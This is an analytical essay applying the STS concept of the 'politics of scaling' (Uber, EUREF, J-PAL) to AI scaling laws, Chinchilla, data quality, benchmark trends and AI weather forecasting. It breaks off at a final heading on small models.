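# The politics of scaling and its application to AI

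## What the 2022 article argues

The politics of scaling is a concept from science and technology studies (STS), which studies how science, technology and society shape one another. To scale something up is to extend a technology, a policy or a firm to many more people, places or resources. Scholars who use the concept hold that the drive to scale up distributes power and narrows the choice of problems, solutions and futures. In *Politicizing science*, Brown (2015) distinguished five meanings of "politics" in STS. Here the word refers to who decides how a society will change and who bears the risk, and has little to do with parties or elections.

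Sebastian Pfotenhauer, Brice Laurent, Kyriaki Papageorgiou and Jack Stilgoe set out the concept in *The politics of scaling*, published in *Social Studies of Science* online in October 2021 and in print in February 2022. Pfotenhauer worked at the Technical University of Munich, and Laurent, Papageorgiou and Stilgoe at institutions in Paris, Barcelona and London. They wrote about a ride-hailing company, an energy campus and anti-poverty trials. Applying their argument to the belief that AI should grow ever larger means extending it beyond those cases.

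### Scale as an instruction

Scale used to be mainly an analyst's term. Geographers used it to describe how far something reaches, and economists to describe how costs fall as output grows. Pfotenhauer and colleagues argue that it has become an "actors' category", a term that the firms, governments and charities under study use themselves to decide what is worth doing. In older markets a company might grow because its product sold, whereas the large technology firms often grow first and look for profit afterwards. Public bodies now pursue scale too. The European Commission organises research into "missions" that divide social challenges into manageable, scalable pieces, and the Behavioural Insights Team, which began as a small unit of the British government, looks for "policy unicorns", nudges with an impact of more than £1 billion.

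The investor Peter Thiel makes the case for scale most bluntly in his 2014 book *Zero to One*, which the article quotes at length near its start. Thiel wants every company in a venture portfolio to be capable of success at "vast scale", because returns follow a power law, with a few companies ending up worth far more than all the others. An investor who believes this would reject a sound business that will stay small.

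Speed matters too. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, and the writer Chris Yeh coined the word blitzscaling for sacrificing efficiency and caution to grow as fast as possible and dominate a market. *The Blitzscaling Basics* (Hoffman and Yeh, 2019) presents it as a set of techniques for reaching "massive scale at incredible speed". Hoffman acknowledged in an interview with Fortune (2018) that a company that does this will spend capital inefficiently and take risks in uncertain times.

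Pfotenhauer and colleagues see blitzscaling as a desire for speed for its own sake. But in GIC's *Reid Hoffman on Blitzscaling* (2021), an interview for Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, Hoffman says blitzscaling "is not the goal" but a response to competition. If competition forces companies to grow fast, one founder's restraint will change very little, and critics would do better to examine who funds the competition. The article allows for this, since it also calls for study of the economic conditions that make scaling attractive.

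Two older ideas lie behind the argument. One is the anthropologist Anna Tsing's account of scalability, the ability to expand without changing the nature of what is done. In *On Nonscalability*, Tsing (2012) argues that things are not scalable by nature and that people have to make them so. Her model is the European sugar plantation in the New World. Planters wiped out the local people, grew cloned cane from cuttings, and brought in enslaved workers who had no ties to the place. Because the plants and workers were interchangeable, a planter could repeat the same scheme on the next piece of land. The scheme was enormously profitable, partly because nobody recorded the extermination and slavery in the accounts. Pfotenhauer and colleagues draw the lesson that we should ask what people had to remove before growth could go smoothly.

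The other idea comes from Bruno Latour's *Give me a laboratory and I will move the world* (1983). As the article summarizes it, a technology works outside the laboratory because people gradually rebuild the world there to resemble the laboratory, so the technology never really leaves it. Latour's example was Louis Pasteur's anthrax vaccine, which could protect animals on French farms only if the farmers adopted some of the laboratory's routines. Whoever controls the technology then gains power. On this view, scaling something up means changing the places that receive it, and it is reasonable to ask whether the people who live there agreed.

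### Uber, EUREF and J-PAL

Uber is the article's most familiar case. In little more than a decade it reached 900 cities in 85 countries, with 75 million active users and 3 million registered drivers, while losing billions. Pfotenhauer and colleagues describe a strategy of predatory pricing, venture capital and hope that each new user would make the service more valuable to the next. Uber maintained that it was a technology business, not a transport business, and that its drivers were "partners". These claims helped it avoid questions about safety and employment. Jonathan Hall, its head of policy research, and the Princeton economist Alan Krueger defended the company, stressing how much drivers gained from flexible hours. But the article also cites Diao, Kong and Zhao, who found that ride-hailing companies had worsened congestion and reduced the use of public transport, with a negligible effect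 on car ownership.

Uber also experiments on its users. Its engineers built a system called XP to test new features, so drivers and passengers see different versions of Uber depending on their location, past use, and social and economic profile. Most of them don't know this, because the consent they give is buried in terms of use that they can only accept or reject as a whole. Facebook did something similar when it ran a psychological experiment on 689,003 users to learn how the mood of the posts they saw affected what they wrote. Some of Uber's experiments took place on the street. In March 2018, one of its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, killed a pedestrian who was walking her bicycle and had not accepted any terms of use.

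The European Energy Forum campus (EUREF) in Berlin is much smaller. It opened in 2008 as a "living lab", a designated area where companies develop and test technologies under supposedly real conditions. Its promoters called it a model for the *Energiewende*, Germany's energy transition, and the city's mayor said that the solutions being tested there would affect everyone's life. More than 150 companies moved in. They worked on small smart grids, e-scooters and charging points in lamp posts, and one engineer spoke of developing things "in a very small, scalable way". But the campus stood on private ground, behind a fence with guarded gates, and was partly exempt from German rules on matters such as road traffic. Some Berliners called it a UFO. The fence made testing easier, but it also made the site less like the city it was supposed to represent.

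The remaining case is the Abdul Latif Jameel Poverty Action Lab (J-PAL) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, created by the economists Abhijit Banerjee and Esther Duflo, who shared the 2019 Nobel prize in economics with Michael Kremer. They are known for randomised controlled trials of development policy. In these trials, researchers randomly choose which people or villages receive an intervention and compare them with those that don't. If the treated group does better, governments and donors can extend the programme to a region or a country. By J-PAL's count, programmes that expanded after its researchers evaluated them have reached over 400 million people.

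### Solutionism, experimentalism and future-oriented value

Pfotenhauer and colleagues find the same elements in all these places. One is solutionism, which means defining problems to fit solutions already at hand, particularly solutions that can be scaled. Their example is obesity. A government can regulate the food industry or encourage people to track their meals with an app. A solutionist treats these as two routes to the same end, although they place the burden on quite different people.

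J-PAL's work on intestinal worms gives a fuller example. A trial in the Delhi area found that deworming young children helped school participation, and it inspired deworming policies in Africa and India. The article reconstructs the reasoning as a chain: poor regions need a more skilled population, skills require schooling, schooling requires attendance, attendance improves when fewer children have worms, and a pill from another country treats the worms. Even if every link is sound, the chain leaves out the shortage of teachers and school buildings, dysfunctional governments, weak protection against child labour, and the terms of world trade. Pfotenhauer and colleagues accept that the health and schooling gains matter, but they object to the ambition to "solve poverty" by such means. This seems a fair criticism of the slogan but less so of the trial, since an economist can test a pill while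 accepting that schools also need teachers.

Experimentalism is the use of local or public tests to justify a wider roll-out. At EUREF, the tests were also displays for foreign delegations, who toured the campus to see that the German energy transition (*Energiewende*) was feasible, so failures were awkward to report. Managers wanted products ready for the market, while some engineers wanted to keep the questions open, and the pressure for quick, scalable results could end a line of development early. Over ten years, the campus's stated purpose changed from the *Energiewende* to smart cities to a Green New Deal, while the technologies on show stayed much the same.

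According to the article, EUREF arguably fell short of its promise to transform Berlin's energy and transport, but other regions still copied it as a way to attract companies and revive a district. The campus format spread without the thing it was meant to prove, which is hard to explain if a living lab is simply a test whose results decide what happens afterwards.

Future-oriented value is money, authority or legitimacy gained now by promising to scale later. The promise usually combines profit with public benefit. For example, Peter Diamandis, a co-founder of Singularity University, a Silicon Valley training ground for entrepreneurs, said, "The best way to become a billionaire is to solve a billion-person problem."

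Uber's investors paid for years of losses because they believed such a promise. Self-driving cars were part of it, because a taxi company without drivers would have far lower costs, and investors took road tests as a sign that this future was coming. In April 2019, a year after the death in Tempe, *The New York Times* reported that investors valued Uber's self-driving unit at $7.25 billion. Late in 2020, Uber handed the unit to a competitor, giving up a plan that had helped it attract investment.

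The article describes Uber as loss-making, which is now out of date. According to secwatch.observer's *Uber Q3 gross bookings up 20% to $59.8B* (2026), a summary of the company's securities filing, Uber made an operating profit of $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, on 4.1 billion trips and with 215 million monthly users. The strategy of growing first and earning later has worked, at least to that extent. It is less clear whether these are the monopoly profits that early investors had in mind, since they come to between 9 and 10 per cent of revenue. The profit also doesn't show who carried the risk in the meantime. Pfotenhauer and colleagues point out that drivers, pedestrians and villagers in a trial regularly share the dangers of an experiment, and that the experimenters rarely ask them what would count as a benefit.

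### Scrutiny before, during and after

If growth itself redistributes power, the usual remedies, including design ethics, come at the wrong time. STS scholars have long pressed for public deliberation "upstream", early in research and development, and proposals for "ethics by design" follow a similar logic. Pfotenhauer and colleagues agree that early choices matter, but object that a technology's politics shift as it spreads and that a firm keeps redesigning its product with what it learns on the way, as Uber does with XP. They criticise the ethics programmes of the big technology companies more strongly, because these appeal to universal principles that hold at any size and so avoid the subject of size.

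They think antitrust law has the opposite fault, because people who want to break up the technology giants start from the power these firms have today and overlook how the firms acquired so much of it so quickly. This criticism is too sweeping, since some antitrust scholars were already studying that process. Lina Khan's 2016 article on Amazon, which they cite, is largely about how the company gave up profits for growth and why the danger in that was hard to recognize under American antitrust law.

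A dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980 underlies both complaints. A young technology is easy to change, but nobody knows what it will do, and by the time its consequences are clear it has become hard to change. Pfotenhauer and colleagues respond by asking for scrutiny before, during and after scaling. They are most interested in the middle stage. For example, self-driving cars need more than extra hardware and data when they leave the test track. Towns may have to change how they police, plan and equip their roads, and protections for vulnerable people come under strain at such times. The researchers suggest that a living lab could be a zone of closer scrutiny instead of lighter regulation.

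The article is vague about how this would work in practice. It mentions some existing methods, such as "stage-gating", in which a project must pass a review before it moves on, and acknowledges that these would need adapting to different speeds and sizes. Much of the rest takes the form of questions, such as how public engagement could have grown along with Facebook, from a Harvard dormitory to 2.5 billion users. That is a good question but a hard one, because in any given year there are thousands of start-ups in dormitories, nobody can tell which of them will reach a billion people, and close scrutiny of them all would be expensive and mostly wasted. The article does not propose a size at which scrutiny should begin or a body to carry it out.

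Pfotenhauer and colleagues worry that rapid scaling closes off many promising directions in favour of a few, and that it moves the choice among them into private hands. They say that theirs is "not necessarily an argument against scale", and neither they nor Tsing hold that the non-scalable is good in itself. Unregulated loggers, for example, can destroy a forest faster than scientific foresters. Pfotenhauer's other work reflects a similar view. Pfotenhauer led SCALINGS, a ten-country study of whether living labs and similar schemes can move to new settings. CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, lists "socially robust scaling" as one of the study's aims. Pfotenhauer told CORDIS that expansion put at risk the ability of such schemes to meet local needs, and the project set out to learn whether they could expand without losing it.

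The article is weaker on the harm done by scaling too slowly. People who go without a useful medicine or a cleaner source of power while it spreads have no more say in the matter than Uber's test subjects. Pfotenhauer and colleagues come closest to this when they discuss climate change, where collective action has been notoriously hard to scale up because people disagree about the problem, the solutions and what is worth protecting. They conclude that wherever scaling looks easy, someone has probably been left out. This is a useful rule of thumb, but it does not help much with deciding when the exclusion is justified.

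### How much three cases can carry

The four authors drew the cases from larger research projects they were already involved in. They chose these cases for their overlapping timelines and relevance to the concept, and they say that the cases "epitomize" elements of the politics of scaling. Cases chosen this way can show what a pattern looks like and how its parts fit together, but not how common it is. Judging that would require cases chosen without regard to outcome, including some where a technology spread widely after open debate and some where a small local project was as closed and self-serving as EUREF at its worst. Without such cases, it is hard to say how much of the trouble comes from scaling and how much from venture capital, weak regulation or ordinary salesmanship.

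The cases also differ more than their shared vocabulary suggests. Uber wanted to dominate a market, while J-PAL has no market to dominate and publishes evidence that anyone can use. Pfotenhauer and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they write that blitzscaling is an explicit blueprint only for companies like Uber, and that for living labs and development economists it is an implicit promise, never fulfilled but useful for persuading partners and donors.

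The article briefly reports trial economists' reply to their critics, which is that money for development is scarce and evidence from trials lets governments put it to the best use. This reply deserves more weight than the article gives it. Somebody will decide how to spend the money with or without a trial, and a minister who decides by instinct or political favour is also experimenting on the poor, but without a control group. Still, the reply answers only part of the criticism. A trial can rank only the interventions that somebody chose to test, and pills are much easier to randomise than trade agreements. Critics also say that the economists treat their findings as specific to one context and yet transferable to others. That criticism can at least be tested, and Tessa Bold and colleagues, whose work appears in the article's reference list, ran an experiment in Kenyan schools on whether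 such results hold elsewhere.

Pfotenhauer and colleagues write very little about AI. They mention the "AI ethics" initiatives of Google and Facebook, which they call problematic, and list AI with neurotechnology and gene editing as fields with proposals for ethics by design. They also mention machine learning in connection with self-driving cars, whose makers continue to collect data on public roads. They do not discuss language models or AI scaling laws, which are fitted curves that relate a model's prediction error to its size, its training data and the amount of computation used to train it.

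## How AI scaling laws became a reason to build bigger

In January 2020, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) set out the scaling law that later work took as its starting point. The team, mostly from OpenAI, trained language models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on 22 million to 23 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They measured each model's loss, a score for how badly it predicts the next token in text it has not seen. The loss fell smoothly as they increased the parameters, the data or the compute (the amount of calculation used in training), while the shape of the network had little effect.

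For a developer who divides the compute in the best way, the fitted relation is

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.05

where L is the loss, C is the compute and C₀ is a constant. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, which is a fall of about 11 per cent. Halving the loss takes 2^20 times the compute, or about a million times as much. As an illustration, take a training run of one petaflop-day, about 10^20 operations, which is very small by current standards. The formula gives a loss of about 2.7, meaning that the model typically gives the correct token a probability of 7 per cent. With ten times the compute, that rises to about 9 per cent.

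The million-fold figure comes from extending the curve and is not a forecast. Kaplan and colleagues noted that the trend must level off, because nobody can predict human language perfectly. Two of their equations also contradicted each other at around 10,000 petaflop-days of compute, a figure they thought could be wrong by a factor of ten either way. They guessed that the loss would stop falling at or before that point, at roughly 1.7, so a model that started at 2.7 would reach the floor before its loss had halved. The contradiction arose because their recipe for efficient training added data very slowly, and that recipe turned out to be the weak part of the paper.

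### Chinchilla

Two years later, a team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained more than 400 models to re-examine how to divide compute between parameters and data. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) interpreted the 2020 fit to mean that a developer with ten times the compute should use 5.5 times the parameters and only 1.8 times the data. Their own results favoured increasing both equally, by about 3.2 times each (the square root of ten).

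The difference came partly from the training schedule. Developers gradually shrink the adjustments they make to a model during training, and Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for this however much data a model was going to see. This made training on smaller amounts of data look worse than it was. Many of their models were also very small.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice by building Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher took the same amount of compute to train, but had four times the parameters and was trained on only 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0, and needed much less compute to run.

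By then several companies had followed the earlier advice. GPT-3, Jurassic-1 and Gopher each had between 175 and 280 billion parameters and were trained on about 300 billion tokens. Another model had 530 billion parameters and was trained on even less data. Hoffmann and colleagues judged such models considerably too large for their compute budgets. The scaling law had shaped what companies built, and researchers corrected it fairly quickly when the evidence went against it.

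The correction did not tell anyone to spend less, however. It told them to find more text. The 2022 paper also fitted a formula with an explicit floor:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens, and E is the loss that would remain even for an ideal model, because text is partly unpredictable. The other letters are constants that researchers estimate from training runs. Their values depend on the model and the method, and *Scaling Down the Scaling Laws* (2026) cautions against treating the exponents as universal. A replication study, *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), cites later work in which the best ratio of tokens to parameters was lower for higher-quality data.

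### From the curve to the data centre

OpenAI's belief in scale predated the scaling curve. In the essay *AI's Scale*, the sociologist of technology MacKenzie (2026) traces it to a particular reading of the history of neural networks. For decades these networks did worse than rival methods, and their supporters blamed the networks' algorithms. Then in 2012 AlexNet, a network running on two graphics chips in a student's bedroom, won an image-recognition contest with an error rate 40 per cent below that of its best conventional rival. Geoffrey Hinton, one of its creators, later said of the earlier failures that "it was mainly a question of scale".

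Ilya Sutskever, another of AlexNet's creators, co-founded OpenAI in 2015. Sam Altman, also a founder, has called the company's early conviction that neural networks would keep improving with scale "religious" in its strength. On MacKenzie's account, the 2020 paper let the company check a belief it already held. This was a respectable test, and it could have failed. The strategy came before the curve, though, so what the curve added was a formula that outsiders could examine and investors could understand.

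In February 2025 Altman wrote that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources that go into it, and that "you can spend arbitrary amounts of money and get continuous and predictable gains". MacKenzie points to the word "log", which means that each further gain costs several times as much as the last. Altman was also writing about intelligence, whereas Kaplan and colleagues measured prediction error. Using their results to justify construction in Louisiana requires assuming that lower prediction error brings greater ability, that ability brings value, and that the value is enough to justify the building.

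Lower loss usually brings greater ability. Kaplan and colleagues left this open in 2020, but Chinchilla's results are good evidence for it. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher and scored higher in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects, though it scored lower in four, including formal logic and college mathematics.

The link between ability and value is looser. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave six models real tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them met the group's standard for an employee, including the two that score highest on its general index of capabilities. A model can be very valuable without replacing an employee, but test scores alone don't show how valuable.

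Whether the value justifies building bigger depends on who receives it and who pays. MacKenzie suggests that companies keep scaling despite diminishing returns partly because they expect the winner to take all, so that even a slightly better model could bring a near-monopoly. This expectation resembles Peter Thiel's power law for venture investors. Under the AI power law, by contrast, each extra unit of compute achieves less than the one before. Together, the two power laws make it reasonable for a company to pay enormous sums for a small improvement. That doesn't make the spending reasonable for everyone else, and MacKenzie notes that the public is also drawn into this scaling through the gas-fired power plants that supply the data centres.

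### What would count against it

People often confuse the scaling law with the scaling hypothesis, the much stronger claim that enlarging known methods will keep producing new and more general abilities. The law is easy to test. Anyone with enough money can specify the model, data and compute, predict the loss, then train the model and compare the result with the prediction. Hoffmann and colleagues refuted part of the 2020 version this way.

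The hypothesis is much harder to refute, because it usually comes without a date or a list of abilities. If a large model disappoints, a believer can say that it was still too small or that the data was poor. Hinton's history encourages this reply, since earlier networks did fail for lack of scale. Believers can also stretch the phrase "known methods" to include whatever technique worked most recently. One could make the hypothesis testable by naming an ability, a method and an amount of compute in advance. Until someone does, no single result can refute it, though evidence can make it more or less plausible, and a good deal of evidence now favours it.

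### Three kinds of scale

The word "scale" also covers several things that tend to grow together in AI. Training scale is the number of parameters in a model and the amount of data and compute used to train it. Deployment scale is how widely the model is used, and corporate scale is how much capital and infrastructure the firm behind it has. The scaling laws of 2020 and 2022 concern only training scale. Deployment scale can grow without more training compute. Chinchilla, for example, was trained with as much compute as Gopher but cost less to run, which made it easier to deploy widely.

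Scaling laws don't fully explain the pursuit of corporate scale. Mark Zuckerberg posted a picture of Hyperion, the data centre that Meta is building in Louisiana, laid over a map of Manhattan. When MacKenzie saw it, he assumed that a critic had made it. Scaling laws can support an argument for larger training runs without showing that firms should be larger or that one company must own so much of the equipment, although the cost of the runs makes it hard for small firms to compete.

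This also complicates applying Anna Tsing's idea of scalability, which is about growth without change, to AI. A sugar planter would have been alarmed if a bigger plantation began to produce something else, but AI developers enlarge their models because they expect them to change. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that smooth improvements in loss might hide "seemingly qualitative changes in capability", and cited the slogan "more is different".

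Tsing's account fits the training process much better than it fits the trained model. If the shape of the network hardly matters and one token is as good as another, a developer can repeat the same procedure with more of everything. Her question about what people removed to make growth smooth then applies to the data, because counting text in tokens means ignoring who wrote it, for whom and how well.

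Training on more data sometimes produces a worse system. Lonneke van der Plas, a language researcher whom MacKenzie interviewed, works on Maltese, which has about half a million native speakers. Much of the Maltese on the internet is bad machine translation, so a developer who collects as much of it as possible gets a much worse system than one who selects carefully.

### Whose standards, and what else grows

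A falling loss means that a model has become better at predicting a particular collection of text. In the 2020 study, that text came from web pages linked in posts on the discussion site Reddit with a score of at least three, which the researchers took as a rough sign that people found the pages interesting. This was a practical choice, but it made the measure depend partly on the taste of Reddit users.

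Diaz and Madaio (2024), in *Scaling Laws Do Not Scale*, distinguish a model's quality for a given group of people, which nobody can observe directly, from the metric used to estimate it. For example, one could evaluate predictive typing by counting how many suggestions a writer accepts or timing how long the writing takes, but either number might be a poor guide to whether the tool helps. As a system reaches more people, it also reaches more groups, whose ideas of a good answer may conflict. A single score can then rise while the model gets worse by some group's standards.

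Diaz and Madaio base their argument on other people's findings, not a new experiment. They also wrongly describe performance as improving "superlinearly" with data, when Kaplan and colleagues found diminishing returns. This mistake doesn't undermine their main argument, which is strongest for matters such as humour, politics and manners, where people want different things, and weaker for arithmetic. But the argument doesn't show that any particular group has lost out. To show that, researchers would have to ask each group what it values and then plot a separate curve for each group as models grow.

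In *On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps*, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) measured how hateful content differs between a smaller and a larger dataset, which the usual scaling curve omits. They sampled 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from LAION-2B-en, public collections of about 400 million and 2 billion captioned images from the web. They used a program to estimate how likely each caption was to be hateful, aggressive or targeted at someone. The Hate Content Rate, the percentage of captions that scored above a chosen threshold, was nearly 12 per cent higher in the larger collection.

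They then compared models with the same architecture trained on each collection. The models had to label photographs of faces as "human being" or one of seven offensive alternatives. Compared with models trained on the smaller collection, those trained on the larger one were half as likely to choose "human being". They were twice as likely to label Black women's faces "criminal", and five times as likely to label Black men's faces that way.

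These results are disturbing for anyone who hoped that more data would dilute the bad data. But two collections are too few to establish a scaling law, and the audit cannot separate the effect of size from other differences in how LAION assembled them. With text, Hoffmann and colleagues found that Chinchilla's unprompted output was about as toxic as Gopher's, although Chinchilla was trained on over four times as much data. They had predicted that larger datasets would increase the quantity of toxic material, "if not the frequency", but in the LAION collections the frequency rose too. The outcome seems to depend heavily on how people select the data, which is a reason to doubt that size can replace selection.

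### Scaling has worked

Critics of scaling have to account for its success, and anyone who said in 2020 that larger language models would only become more fluent was wrong. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of task a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that this "time horizon" doubled every four months on METR's original plot. In November 2026 METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research were still growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

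The trend also holds up well under scrutiny. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a LessWrong writer, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent under every variation tried, although the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3. However, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Progress also varies across kinds of work. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

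It is harder to say how much of this success came from training scale. Much of the gain in coding and mathematics came from reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for answers that a computer can check. The 2020 law does not cover that kind of training. Developers have scaled up reinforcement learning too, so the gains give the broad hypothesis some support, but better methods also contributed.

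The falling price of AI also suggests that scale is not the only source of progress. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) calculated that the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games fell 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a score of 75 per cent on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question with OpenAI's o3. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents with GPT-5.6 Luna. The price of compute fell far more slowly, so cheaper chips can explain only part of the drop. Some of it may reflect companies giving up the premium they charge for a new ability.

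In February 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time. In April, it told developers that it would withdraw the model from its programming interface in July, because the newer GPT-4.1 did as well or better on many tasks at much lower cost. Such falling prices weaken the case for assuming that anyone who wants a given ability must keep paying for the largest model. They do not refute the hypothesis, because an expensive model may be needed to reach an ability first, and cheaper ones may then learn from it. The withdrawal does not refute the scaling law either, since GPT-4.5 may have reached exactly the loss that its designers predicted.

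### A true regularity as an ideology

An ideology here means a set of beliefs, true or false, that makes a choice serving some people's interests look like a necessity. The scaling law holds within the range that researchers have tested, but people can still use it to settle questions it does not address, such as who should own the data centres or whose language a model should serve well. Altman's remark about arbitrary amounts of money comes close to this, because it presents a decision about spending as if it followed from the scaling law.

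One sign of ideology is that people draw the same conclusion whatever the evidence. Chinchilla changed the training recipe and a cheaper model replaced GPT-4.5, yet the compute used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since the early 2010s, according to the Epoch AI estimate that MacKenzie cites. A defender can fairly reply that developers kept building bigger models because it kept working, and METR's evidence supports this. But this reply is only about whether larger models will be more capable. A government could accept every figure in the 2020 paper and still decide that an 11 per cent lower loss is not worth ten times the compute.

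## How scaling shapes the problems AI addresses and the tests it undergoes

Belief in scale also affects which problems researchers take seriously. One paper examined models that are well calibrated on average, meaning that their confidence matches how often they are right, but badly calibrated for some groups of cases. A peer reviewer wondered whether the problem "would vanish as the data and model become larger" and asked for a demonstration. Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker (2025), in *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI*, cite this review as an example of the pressure to work at large scale.

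The reviewer's question was fair, because bigger models no longer have many of the faults of earlier ones. But it recast a reliability problem as a matter of model size, which only someone with plenty of compute could investigate. This is a form of solutionism, in which the problem is defined to fit a solution already at hand, in this case scale.

### Scale thinking

Hanna and Park (2020), in *Against Scale*, describe a habit they call "scale thinking". People who think this way regard the ability to grow as morally good, because serving more people with fewer resources looks like the opposite of waste. They count things, because showing growth requires numbers, and look for the few parts of a system that can stay the same while the rest expands. This standard gives little weight to some needs, such as haircuts, since "a barbershop doesn't scale", as the investor Paul Graham put it.

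Scaling a standard product disadvantages people who don't fit it. Hanna and Park cite an example from Safiya Noble's work on search engines. Kandis, who owned a salon for Black customers in a mostly white college town, struggled to get it listed on the review site Yelp. Many customers were reluctant to "check in" through Yelp because they already felt watched enough.

Hanna and Park's alternative is mutual aid, in which people meet one another's needs directly and try to change the conditions behind them. During the coronavirus pandemic in 2020, volunteers at Bed-Stuy Strong, a network in Brooklyn, chose software that helped them notice how neighbours differed, such as who was elderly or lived with children. They expected that someone who delivered food one week might need it the next. The example is appealing, but Hanna and Park don't say how many people the network fed or missed. Another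 of their examples, the Black Panthers' free breakfast programme, partly supports scaling, since they note that the federal government could use it as a model for a national programme.

The essay predates ChatGPT, and general-purpose AI weakens one of its claims. Hanna and Park hold that a scalable product needs similar users, but one chatbot can give a barber and a hydrologist different answers. General-purpose AI does less to weaken their point about the choice of problems. If a country has too few qualified teachers, an AI company will naturally see the problem as children lacking personal tutors, which a model can supply, and will have less to say about teachers' pay, training and class sizes.

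### Which problems need a large model

Varoquaux and colleagues reject the assumptions that greater scale drives better performance and that every interesting problem needs a large model. They have good evidence against the second. Models that need only about 1 gigabyte of memory for outlining organs in medical scans, and 0.7 gigabytes for finding objects in photographs, perform well, whereas a large language model can need more than 20 gigabytes. For tables of figures, which are common in business, methods based on decision trees predict better than neural networks and run much faster. Logistic regression, a simple, decades-old statistical method, predicted patients' outcomes after epilepsy surgery as well as deep learning did. A robot that can serve dishes used a vision model with only 11 million parameters, and its success depended mainly on how a human trained it.

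Extra accuracy can also stop being useful. Booking.com found that, past a certain point, better predictions no longer brought the company more value.

The evidence against the first assumption is weaker. Varoquaux and colleagues show that scores level off as models grow on several standard tests, and that language models of similar size differ as much as models of different sizes do. But scores on any test with a maximum must level off eventually, and a plateau in outlining organs is a poor guide to whether scale helps with long programming tasks. They claim to refute the assumption, but their evidence shows only that scale is one of several causes of progress. They also say that scale is useful in some cases and that they object to the excessive attention it gets.

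That attention leaves less for other questions, such as how certain a model should be, what causes what, and whether anyone can explain a model's answers. Varoquaux and colleagues ask reviewers not to demand experiments costlier than those already in a paper. They also want researchers to compare every large system with a simple one, which would cost little. They point to a study of deep learning on patients' health records whose appendices showed that logistic regression performed just as well.

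### Two ways to scale a weather forecast

Weather forecasting was a global enterprise long before AI companies took it up. For *Regimes of Scale in AI Meteorology*, Martin and Lin (2026) interviewed 18 forecasters and other weather specialists in the United States in 2025 and 2026. Eight of them also worked with AI methods. Martin and Lin do not cite Pfotenhauer and colleagues, but their interviews describe AI being applied as a solution to a problem that other people had already defined.

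Meteorology grew by what Martin and Lin call state scale. National agencies collect and share measurements, and forecasters use physical laws to fit local readings into regional and then global models. The system can cover more of the world without changing its nature, which is close to Anna Tsing's idea of scalability. Technology companies grow by entrepreneurial scale, in which more users supply more data, the data improve the model, and the better model attracts more users. This loop is unusual elsewhere. Doubling the number of people who use a weather app, for example, will not usually improve its forecasts.

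The two approaches differ first over observations. Sensors near the ground are plentiful, but friction and local terrain disturb the air there, so their readings add little to a global model. Readings from balloons, aircraft and satellites add much more, and public bodies produce most of them. Private companies mainly have ground sensors, which their clients place at trouble spots, such as dangerous stretches of road, rather than in the even grid a model needs. Some interviewees hoped AI could use such data anyway, because an AI model does not depend on the equations that limit ground readings to local use.

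AI developers and meteorologists also clash over data. The first wave of AI weather models, from Nvidia, Huawei and Google DeepMind, all learned from ERA-5, a European reconstruction of past weather. Meteorologists made it by using a physics-based model to fill the gaps between scattered observations, so one interviewee called training on it "a model training a model". The developers claimed to need little knowledge of meteorology, but the data their models learned from already contained a great deal of it, supplied by public agencies. Some companies now want to train directly on satellite readings, which already cover the globe and can be privately owned. Several meteorologists objected that satellites measure the atmosphere only indirectly, so their readings are "basically models" as well.

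The last clash is over whether the forecasts are physically consistent. Huawei reported that its model ran more than 10,000 times faster than the leading physics-based one, and interviewees saw uses for that speed, such as quicker air-quality warnings. But hydrologists and air-quality modellers feed weather forecasts into their own models, and they expect temperature, pressure and snow to obey the same physical laws. An AI model may forecast 80 degrees Fahrenheit and two feet of snow in the same place. At one workshop, forecasters told a researcher on Google DeepMind's GraphCast that this problem prevented them from using it. The researcher asked which metrics interested them and offered to optimise for those.

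That offer is a small example of solutionism. The forecasters wanted many quantities to be consistent, and the researcher treated this as a missing score. The offer might still have helped, since developers can sometimes train a model to respect a constraint once somebody specifies it. But the head of a weather company who described the exchange asked whether everyone who relies on physically consistent forecasts would have to switch to AI models too. That would resemble what Bruno Latour describes in his account of Pasteur's vaccine, where farms had to become more like the laboratory.

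Eighteen interviews in one country cannot establish whose forecasts are more accurate, and meteorologists have some interest in defending their field. The case is still useful because both sides are large, so the dispute is more about who owns forecasting than how big it should be. State forecasting took decades and hundreds of institutions to build, and it produced public forecasts so good that private companies struggled to sell better ones. Insurers and many others rely on those forecasts as a common base. Martin and Lin warn that observations companies sell on the open market cannot be part of the public supply.

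### The case for small models

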